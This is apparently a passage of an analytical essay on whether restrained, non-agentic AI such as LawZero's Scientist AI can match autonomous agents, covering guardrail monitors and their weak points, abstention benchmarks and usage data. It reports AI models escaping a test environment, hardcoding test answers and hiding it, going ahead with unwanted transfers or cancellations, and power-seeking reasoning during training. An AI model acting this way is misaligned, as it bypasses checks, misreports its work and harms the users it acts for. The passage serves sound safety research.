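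*The Scientist AI*, a white paper for LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides the system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which gives the probability that a statement is true. Later papers call the estimator the predictor. Only the predictor has to be neutral. The generator can produce misleading arguments as long as the predictor assesses them fairly, just as a court can listen to a biased lawyer as long as the judge is impartial.

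To keep the predictor from learning to imitate people, LawZero would rewrite the training data, a step it calls contextualization. Suppose a website contains the sentence "The Earth is flat." An ordinary language model learns to produce that sentence. The rewritten data would instead state that a certain website made this claim on a certain date, which is true even if the claim is false. Only measurements, the results of computer programs and mathematical proofs would appear as plain facts. Everything else would be recorded as an act of communication, with a note of who said it, when and where.

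The predictor then estimates whether the claim is true. Suppose it starts with a probability of 50%, and the source would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The probability then rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, once the source makes the claim. If the source were equally likely to make the claim either way, the probability would stay at 50%. The predictor would treat a million pages repeating the claim mostly as evidence about the people who repeat it.

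Most human knowledge appears in the data as claims, so the predictor might get too little practice at judging facts in subjects such as history. To address this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the generator to include the truth of each claim in the data among the possible explanations for why somebody made it. The predictor then has to estimate the probability that the claim is true as well as the probability that somebody would make it.

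This leaves an old problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. The predictor might learn to treat "it is true that X" as meaning "an expert would say X". The two usually agree, so the mistake would be hard to notice, and it would matter most where the experts are wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the real meaning because it explains more with fewer assumptions. If a drug works, that one fact accounts for trial results, doctors' reports and patients' recoveries, whereas a theory about what people say has to account for each separately. They present this as an assumption to test and accept that a network might still contain knowledge that it never expresses in words.

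### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Wanting to predict events accurately can itself be a motive for interfering with them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor rewarded in training for forecasts that later came true would have a similar opportunity whenever people acted on its forecasts.

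LawZero's remedy is a rule called consequence invariance, under which nothing that happens because of a prediction may influence training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of past data, and its score depends only on how well its probabilities fit that data. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the predictor based on how each performed after release. The predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts, but those effects never change its score in training.

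Bengio and colleagues express this rule mathematically as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn, and publishing a forecast changes the odds. Someone who wanted the marker at +5 would forecast a move to the right whenever it was below 5 and to the left whenever it was above. A predictor that obeys the symmetry cannot favour +5 over −5, because any push it gives at +3 must be mirrored at −3. It could still push the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which symmetries are available.

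A separate difficulty is that a forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a higher forecast would frighten depositors into withdrawing and raise the chance to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, and whoever picks one helps decide whether the bank survives. In other cases no forecast is accurate. If the bank will fail unless a warning brings in regulators who save it, a warning would be false, and so would a forecast that the bank is safe.

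The designers handle this by training the predictor to estimate the chance of failure if the published forecast were 5%, then if it were 20%, and so on, treating the published number as set from outside. Each question has one right answer, so the predictor has no choice to make. Separate software then chooses which forecast to publish, using a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. The choice between 5% and 90% still affects events, but people can see how it is made. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

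Consequence invariance will also be hard to maintain across versions. The rule allows the effects of an old predictor to enter a new one's training data as ordinary records. But a company that drops an unpopular predictor and keeps a popular one is selecting predictors by their consequences, even if each training run follows the rule.

### What the safety result proves

Consequence invariance removes a reason for dangerous goals to develop, but they might still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is very unlikely.

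The ideal predictor would give exactly the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and its data. A real network only comes close, and the question is whether its remaining errors could add up to a plan. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit, even with a safety filter checking each answer. They then prove the following bound, which holds at every stage of training:

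chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

If a vast number of untrained networks were sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal, R would be the highest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous networks within any group. The chance that the network is dangerous is therefore at most C × R in each group. Since the network belongs to one of the groups at any moment, the chance is also at most C × R overall.

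If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. If C were instead a trillion, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out. The case for safety therefore depends on whether C and R are actually small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The argument for R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one network in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

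That figure is only an illustration, and it depends heavily on the errors being independent. If one network in a hundred had the mistaken belief that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, that belief alone could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share would be one in a hundred. The theorem does not assume independence, but without independence there is much less reason to think that R is tiny. If the belief came from the data, even the ideal predictor would have it. Harm in the theorem is defined by the ideal predictor's own estimates, so such a case would not count as dangerous.

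The argument for C is that nothing in training favours harm. Training favours accurate networks, and would favour dangerous ones only if danger happened to accompany a feature that training selects for. Yudkowsky's view of planning suggests how this might happen. If the best predictors of difficult problems work by searching for plans, training for accuracy might also select for something that pursues goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to make false statements about harm, which training would penalise. They require questions about harm to make up a minimum share of the training so that averaging does not hide these errors. This is a sensible precaution, but a network that was honest in all but a few rare situations would receive only a small penalty.

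Readers who doubt that C is small can use a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal one, which makes no choices. This result doesn't show how dangerous the predictor might be before it gets close to the ideal, and it still requires the safety filter to work well when the ideal predictor runs it.

### Checking other systems' actions

The safety filter, or guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate the effects of releasing an answer. It compares the probability of harm, H, in two cases:

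Δ = logit P(H if the answer is released) − logit P(H if it is withheld)

Here logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If Δ reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, meaning that answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

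Because Δ is based on odds, it can be larger for a small increase in risk than for a big one. A rise from 0.01% to 1% gives a Δ of 4.6, while a rise from 30% to 50% gives only 0.85. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and allow the second, though the second adds twenty times as much risk. Designers could correct this with a separate limit on the total increase in risk.

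The same calculation works for an agent's actions. Before an agent runs a program or sends a payment, ordinary software would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to cause each harm on a list, and block the action if the risk was too high. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, calls Scientist AI the ideal way to monitor the most advanced systems. Scientist AI would have no aims of its own, whereas an ordinary monitor trained in the same way as the agent might share the agent's faults.

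Three practical problems remain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find dangerous actions that the guardrail cannot detect. Small risks also accumulate. If the threshold were 0.01 and each of 1,000 actions came just under it, their combined effect could multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition that developers would have to establish. Finally, the method assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is often untrue when an agent is controlling a power grid or assisting in surgery.

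In this role, Scientist AI would be a guard, since the agent would keep whatever goals it had. Scientist AI would count as designing out the danger only where people used it instead of an agent, for example to assess medical hypotheses.

People can undo that choice. A user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, and have a program carry out the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore stop the public from asking how agents would behave. That ban would also block many harmless questions, such as how patients would respond to a reminder or how a rival firm would react to a price cut. Even if the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, according to the announcement, there is still a trade-off between safety and the range of questions people can ask.

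### What LawZero has built

Nobody has yet built a complete Scientist AI. The 2026 safety case specifies what contextualization has to achieve, but gives no method for achieving it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales. In late November 2026, the only experiments on LawZero's research page concerned existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence and found that the models could identify that sentence, often without a mistake. This suggests that a model might be able to tell when it is in training, but the experiments did not test the Scientist AI design.

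Rewriting the data would be an enormous job, because software would have to sort most of the written record into facts and claims. Anyone who could fool that software could plant false facts. LawZero also has to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. It would therefore have to pay to teach the predictor much of what other developers' models have already learned. LawZero (2026) announced in July that year a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and testing the core components at scale.

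Finding good theories is another difficulty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares it to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The system can measure how good a theory is once it finds it, but it cannot see the theories it has missed. Bengio and colleagues would start it with all the theories that human scientists have proposed. They expect performance to keep improving with computing power because the system can generate its own training examples. They also argue that the rewritten data lose no information that a language model would use. These are reasons to think the predictor could match current models, but no experiment has shown that it does.

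LawZero also has a quicker plan, which is to train an existing model further so that it can serve as a guardrail. The argument for the model's safety would be weaker, because it might keep tendencies it learned from human text and from rewards.

For now, Scientist AI supports premise 4 in the way that Phoenix's nanofactory supported premise 1, by showing how the parts could fit together if somebody could make them. It is easier to test than the nanofactory was, because researchers already have working language models. Bengio and colleagues suggest training one further on rewritten data and comparing its safety and reasoning with the original's. They also suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks of similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, although finding none would not prove it.

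## Whether agents must outperform tools

Suppose developers can build capable AI without open-ended goals, by Drexler's route or by Bengio's. Premise 5 adds that people would still get most of the value. The best-known argument to the contrary comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern's tool is a strict one that only computes and reports, while people approve and carry out every action. The argument makes three claims:

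1. Agents act better than tools, because they don't have to wait for a person at each step.
2. Agents also learn and reason better, because choosing what to compute, look up or try next is itself a kind of action.
3. An agent can always restrict itself to reporting, so it can never do worse than a tool.

Premise 5 could survive all three, because it allows the tool to be somewhat worse. It fails only if the gap is large.

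### An hour of checking

Gwern's first claim is partly about what people want. A driver wants to be at the destination and has no use for directions otherwise. The rest of the claim is about speed, and it relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, then for the whole job

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

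Suppose a ten-hour job includes one hour of human checking. If AI does the other nine hours a hundred times faster, they shrink to 0.09 hours and the whole job takes 1.09 hours, which is about 9 times faster. As the AI gets faster, the hour of checking makes up a larger share of the total time. If software also does the checking a hundred times faster, the job takes 0.1 hours, which is 100 times faster.

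| Speed of the AI | Time with human checking | Time with automated checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 1.9 hours | 1 hour | 1.9 |
| 100 times human | 1.09 hours | 6 minutes | 10.9 |
| 1,000 times human | 1.009 hours | 36 seconds | 101 |

The effect on premise 5 depends on whether one measures hours saved or total output. In the middle row, the version with a human check saves 8.91 hours of work and the automated version saves 9.9, so the check reduces the benefit by only a tenth. A law firm with twenty contracts a week would use this measure. A company that wanted to run as many such jobs as possible, with only one person to check them, would get less than a tenth of the output it could get from the automated version.

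The company could hire more checkers. Amdahl's law limits how soon a single job can finish, but ten people can check ten jobs at once, and each check costs an hour's wages. AI might also shorten the check. If it cut the hour to six minutes, the job would take 0.19 hours and be about 53 times faster, but the gain is real only if the shorter check still catches the serious mistakes.

Gwern's own examples make a weaker case for keeping a human involved. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking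 on the wrong square.

Chess is unusual, however, because the program has an exact definition of winning. A client who reviews the plans for a house supplies information that the software lacks, so removing the client would save time but produce a worse house.

Drexler also answers the argument about speed with his idea of overseeing automated research from outside. People need not slow the work down if they set its objectives and monitor it instead of taking part in every round. For example, suppose a system improves a chip design over 1,000 rounds of one minute each. If an engineer spent ten minutes approving each round, the job would take 183 hours. If the engineer instead set the objective, watched for trouble and spent an hour on the finished design, it would take less than 18 hours.

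This approach also suits proofs and circuit designs, which people can test before using. It doesn't work for trading or missile defence, where every round affects the world and the damage may be complete before a monitor reacts. An agent that manages a hospital's appointments falls in between, since staff can reverse most, but not all, of its mistakes the next morning. Drexler limited the argument to basic AI research and said that applications raise different concerns.

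His reply also concedes something to Gwern, because a system that runs 1,000 rounds without approval is no longer a strict tool. It is still an AI service, because its task and resources are limited, and premise 5 requires only that people keep the consequential decisions.

### Thinking as a series of choices

Gwern's second and more original claim is that a tool would be less intelligent as well as slower. The examples start inside a neural network, where a mechanism called attention lets a translation system focus on the words that matter most for the next part of the translation, and other mechanisms let a network compute for longer on hard problems. During training, software can choose the most useful examples or design the network itself. Outside the computer, a system can choose experiments.

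Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. A laboratory might want to find the temperature at which a protein stops working, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing temperatures at random would take about a thousand tests, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time would take ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, for a permitted error ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind.

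Sometimes a system can hardly learn without acting. A record of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, whereas a robot that tries its best guess and adjusts can improve steadily. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

These examples show that many kinds of choice are useful, but they use the word "action" very broadly. Attention changes nothing outside the network, and even a language model that only answers questions depends on it. AlphaGo's self-play happened on simulated boards. Even the protein experiment could use a strict tool that names the next temperature for a technician to test. That would be easy for ten tests but unworkable for a robot that needs a million attempts.

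None of this requires a goal without limits. The program looking for the right temperature is finished after the tenth test. Gwern's second claim is therefore a strong objection to a tool that must ask before every step, but a much weaker one to a system that is allowed to act freely within a bounded task.

### Knowing when not to act

Gwern calls the argument for the third claim a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose not to act. The agent's possible behaviours therefore include all of the tool's and more, so its best behaviour must be at least as good as the tool's best.

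The mathematics is correct, but it concerns the best possible agent, while developers have to use the agent that training produces. Gwern acknowledges this by assuming the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first assumption directly in *AgentAbstain* by building 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task contains a single change, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

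The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, completing the one it should have done and declining the other. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and declined 59.1% of those they should have declined. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before finding that they could not make the new booking. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

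Some failures were harmless. In about 18% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent held back but didn't tell the user why. In another 22% it went ahead. Suppose an agent should decline 5 of every 100 jobs, and a human check would catch them all. At that 22% rate, an unchecked agent would wrongly carry out about one job in every hundred. If dropping the check saved an hour on each of the other 95, the saving would disappear once the average mistake wasted more than about 85 hours of work. Dropping the check might therefore make sense for sorting photographs but not for moving money.

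A tool built on the same model would misjudge many of the same cases, because the models were about as bad at declining to write a report as at declining to act. But the tool would only give its user a bad recommendation, and the user could still keep the flight.

Better performance on tasks did not bring better restraint. Within each model, success on one half of a pair was almost uncorrelated with success on the other, and the average correlation was slightly negative. Training for correct answers may even make restraint worse. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason improved their accuracy in mathematics and science but made them worse at recognizing questions that have no answer. A likely reason is that when only correct answers are rewarded, declining to answer earns nothing.

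The fault appears to be correctable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) traced it to the same stage of training and found that the models often identified the missing information early but kept reasoning. Rewarding efficient reasoning made them better at abstaining. In Liu and colleagues' tests, newer Claude and Gemini models were also considerably better at declining than older ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly better at declining tasks than at completing them. Gwern's third claim was therefore false of typical agents in early 2026, but it may become true as developers train for restraint.

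### One system or many services

Drexler's critics also questioned whether a set of limited services could match one system that learns everything together. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote an early summary of Drexler's report, based his objection on end-to-end training, in which a single network learns to go from raw input to final output without engineers designing the steps between. End-to-end training had already beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language. Shah expected services to come first, because structured methods need less computing power, but he thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

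Ngo doubted that difficult work could be divided neatly among separate services. His example in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* was writing the post itself. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how a service that understood ideas would pass such an impression to a service that wrote essays. People also use the same mental faculties for most jobs, so building those faculties once might take less work than building them again for each service. Ngo thought powerful services would be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into anything competitive.

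Drexler thought that separate components could learn their subjects more deeply. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child running after a ball, but a component that models human behaviour could have learned about it from playgrounds. He found it implausible that training one network by trial and reward for both driving and witty conversation would give the best results.

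The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, compared the question to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. Making it works better when the work needs close coordination with the firm's other decisions, or when a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars reject Marx's prediction that unregulated firms would become huge. Hanson thought the critics were making a mistake similar to Marx's about software. He said that even the best learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and that much larger ones would need more.

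Language models have since settled the part of this dispute about training in Shah and Ngo's favour, because one network trained on many kinds of data has replaced many specialized ones. Drexler's example of the ball now supports their view, since a general model can apply what it learned about playgrounds to a road.

Drexler and Hanson have a stronger case on how people use the trained model. Separate copies can still do separate jobs. If many jobs need the same abilities, that is a good reason to share a model, but a weak reason to give all its copies a single continuing purpose.

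Ngo's objection is stronger for the service that coordinates the others, which needs broad knowledge and may have to run for the whole project. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this job among bounded services too. If so, their disagreement would be about how much performance is lost by dividing the job, which neither could measure in 2019.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Gwern expected systems confined to a fixed set of data to fall behind, because more data of the same kind would add little. Language models are a large exception, since they acquired their broad abilities by predicting text that people had already written. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, pointed out that developers had devoted the vast majority of these models' computing power to prediction. In his view, this produced a generic problem-solver that could supply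 intelligence to an agent without being one.

Language models also give Gwern's side some support, because the text they learn from records centuries of people's experiments, arguments and mistakes. In a sense, other agents had already done the exploring. Gwern also noted that GPT-3 could imitate agents well even though it had learned only to predict, which makes such a model a less clear example of a tool.

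After 2023, developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming, and performance rose a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models new abilities or makes them use old ones more reliably. To test this, they let a model try each problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model from before this training catches up after enough attempts, the training mostly improved reliability.

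*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why reinforcement learning improved a small model, Qwen3-4B. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the training raised its single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice of word, or piece of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

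A few substitutions can have a large effect because each one can redirect everything that follows. But the original model wrote the other 96%, which suggests that it already had most of the necessary skill and lacked judgement at a few decisive points. With 256 attempts, the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems and the fully trained model solved 61.4%, so the training had also made the model's attempts less varied.

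*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning might not extend a model's abilities because problems the model never solves produce no reward to learn from. It proposes a curriculum as a remedy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is more optimistic about reinforcement learning itself, and argues that a model can master simple steps and combine them into solutions it could not previously reach. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), training first concentrates on familiar solutions, which can narrow a model's range, but may widen that range if it continues long enough.

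For premise 5, the practical difference between ability and reliability depends on how easily people can check an answer. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs could check all 64 attempts and keep one that works. A doctor with 64 conflicting diagnoses would have no such program. Training a model by reinforcement learning does not by itself make it an agent, because a model trained this way to do mathematics may still only report answers.

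Gwern's second claim has more direct support from tasks in which a model must act to find the answer. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and questions such as the nationality of a film's director. The model must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 problems and another to imitate expert solutions to the same problems. Each copy then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that required one search to build on another, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

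The original model solved 77 of the questions at least once, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the imitator solved 73. The gain of four over the original is too small to prove much. Only one of those two models solved each of six questions, and the trained copy solved five of them, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The trained copy's advantage over the imitator is more convincing, because it solved nine of the ten questions that only one of them solved. Learning from its own searches apparently taught the model something that copying an expert's searches did not. Most of the improvement was in how it used what it found, rather than in what it searched for.

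The task was also bounded, since the model could only read documents and stopped when it gave an answer. The experiment is good evidence that practice in acting makes a system more capable, and the system that benefited had nothing resembling an open-ended goal.

### Whether effectiveness brings persistence

Bounded agents would offer little safety if the training that makes them effective also gave them goals that outlast their tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Another is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes made programs pass their tests by writing in the expected answers and, according to users, sometimes hid this. The supplement argues that longer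 tasks require more initiative, so training on them should make AIs even more driven.

The examples do show systems pursuing a result in ways that nobody wanted. Agents also did this in the abstention tests. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had already received that information and carried on anyway. But persisting with a task is different from seeking power or resisting shutdown for the sake of later goals. In the discussion of his summary of Drexler, Shah noted that the training methods of 2019 all optimized over limited periods, and that it was unclear how to use them to produce systems with longer-term goals.

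Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tracked the second kind of behaviour during the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers had released many intermediate versions. They gave each version the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether the answers showed power-seeking reasoning.

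The rate was 25.0% after the model learned from example answers and 38.2% after it learned from comparisons between better and worse ones. It then reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger version of the model, it was 35.5% after the example answers and 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning. The rate should not have fallen if effectiveness training always strengthened these tendencies.

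The result is limited in several ways. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (pieces of text). Reinforcement learning often makes answers longer, so some from later in training may have ended before the incriminating part. Above all, the model was trained on problems with checkable answers, and the prompts tested only what it wrote about imaginary situations. The prompts did not test how a model acts after training on tasks that last for days, where overcoming obstacles and keeping access to resources would help it earn the reward.

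## How much value AI delivers without autonomy

Under Premise 5, restrained AI can be somewhat worse than an autonomous agent, so the question is how much value people would lose. "Value" can mean scientific benefit, revenue or labour saved, and these don't always rise together. A better hurricane forecast may save many lives and earn its developer almost nothing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, similarly distinguished value from speed in a survey of 349 technical workers. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes instead of days. If they would never have bothered to build it by hand, the days saved greatly overstate its value.

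The loss also depends on how strict the policy is. A strict tool-only policy would leave every action to a person, but premise 5 also allows agents with bounded tasks, as long as people make the consequential decisions.

### Predictions that people act on

Weather forecasting is one of the best cases for a strict tool. Google DeepMind (2026) published a model that predicts the path, strength and wind structure of tropical cyclones. On average, its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that ordinarily takes about a decade. The extra day of warning matters a great deal because cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people and caused $1.4 trillion in losses over the past 50 years.

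The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* explains that meteorologists treat such models as guidance and allow for each one's biases when they write a forecast. The model doesn't issue the warnings. An agent with authority to order an evacuation might save a few minutes, but that would add almost nothing to the benefit, since people need many hours to leave a coast.

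Protein-structure prediction works in much the same way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or longer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A biologist still chooses which protein to examine and decides what to do with the prediction.

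AlphaFold is one of many specialized scientific models. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 2,600 of them across the scientific disciplines and finds that researchers cite them heavily. But forecasts and protein structures are favourable examples, because prediction was the hard part and people were ready to use the results. In most research, prediction is only one of many steps.

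### Scientists' time

Codreanu and colleagues also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. That is about 15% of a 45-hour week. If the saved hours were as productive as the others, a scientist could do about 18% more work.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The survey also covered AI of every kind, so agents must account for some of the seven hours. The study's analysis of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini suggests that ordinary assistance accounts for much of the time saved, since scientists used Gemini for general analysis, programming and preparing manuscripts.

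The saved time didn't always lead to finished research. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that making some stages easier moves the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) also reported that AI was helping less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

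This bottleneck reduces the advantage some agents have over tools. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, an agent that proposes a thousand is hardly more useful than a tool that proposes a hundred. An agent that ran the experiments could be much more useful, but it could run them as a bounded service with a fixed list of permitted chemicals, as in the cancer drug example.

Scientists who use chatbots often stay involved in the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked many of the other answers outside the chat, so the lack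 of a follow-up doesn't show blind trust.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions from its chatbot and its programming agent, Claude Code. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, Anthropic estimated that existing AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a new research project if scientists used it fully. The median was 38%, more than twice the share that Codreanu's scientists said they were saving. The gap may exist partly because scientists don't yet use everything the AI can do, and partly because Anthropic sells the AI and may be too optimistic about it.

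### Proofs and proteins

Agents have the clearest advantage in scientific work that is done entirely on a computer and whose results software can check. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but 新智元 reported that they accounted for 32.7% of the research conversations in Claude Code.

Formalizing mathematical proofs is an even stronger example. It requires rewriting every step in a language that a program can check. In 2026 Anthropic used dozens of agents under one researcher to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. Projects of this size would take far longer if a mathematician had to submit each attempt by hand and paste back each error message.

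These agents still had a bounded task, which ended when the checker accepted the proof. Nobody had to approve the intermediate steps, because failed steps did no harm and the checker rejected them. Allowing bounded agents would therefore preserve almost all of this benefit, most of which a strict tool-only policy would give up.

Protein design is a mixed case. In November 2026 OpenAI used its general-purpose GPT-6 models to design proteins to attach to chosen targets, with specialized models helping to supply sequences and select candidates. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests. A general model can plan the work and write code, but a specialized model may be better at judging a sequence, and laboratory tests are needed to find out whether a protein works. The 11% figure therefore doesn't measure how much autonomy contributed. Anthropic reported that its own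 protein designers used its Mythos 5 model to speed up some parts of drug design by about ten times, but that figure is for experts working with a model.

A strict tool-only policy would plausibly keep more than half of AI's current benefit to science, perhaps two-thirds. Specialized predictors would lose almost nothing, and scientists could still get most of their help with reading and writing, but mathematics and computing would lose a great deal. Allowing bounded agents might raise the share above nine-tenths. Both figures are rough judgements, because nobody has measured the value of a hurricane forecast, a formal proof and an hour of a biologist's time on a common scale.

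The strict policy looks much worse when compared with what AI might do later. If AI took over 38% of research hours, the same scientists could do 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6, times as much research. Anthropic's estimate for fully automated research was 16 times as much. The gain over research without AI is 0.6 in the first case and 15 in the second, so the first gain is about 4% of the second. The sixteenfold figure is a scenario rather than a forecast, and full automation could still consist of bounded tasks. But a policy that gives up little in 2026 could later give up a great deal if people remained the slowest part of every project.

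### Asking and delegating

Usage records give some idea of what people would pay for in AI without agents. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT classified about 49% of use as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing (summarized in *How People Are Using ChatGPT*, 2025). According to a passage quoted in National Review, asking was growing faster than doing, and users rated the answers more highly.

An AI can do work for someone without being an agent. A chatbot asked to draft an email does the writing but only returns text, and the same is true of many requests that Anthropic calls automation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reported that in November 2025, users worked together with Claude in 52% of conversations and took a more hands-off approach in 45%. Anthropic found that most use was hands-off among customers who connected Claude to their own software.

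In 2026 many users moved to AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, by how many people used each product and how many tokens it produced over four weeks ending in June 2026.

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
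| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

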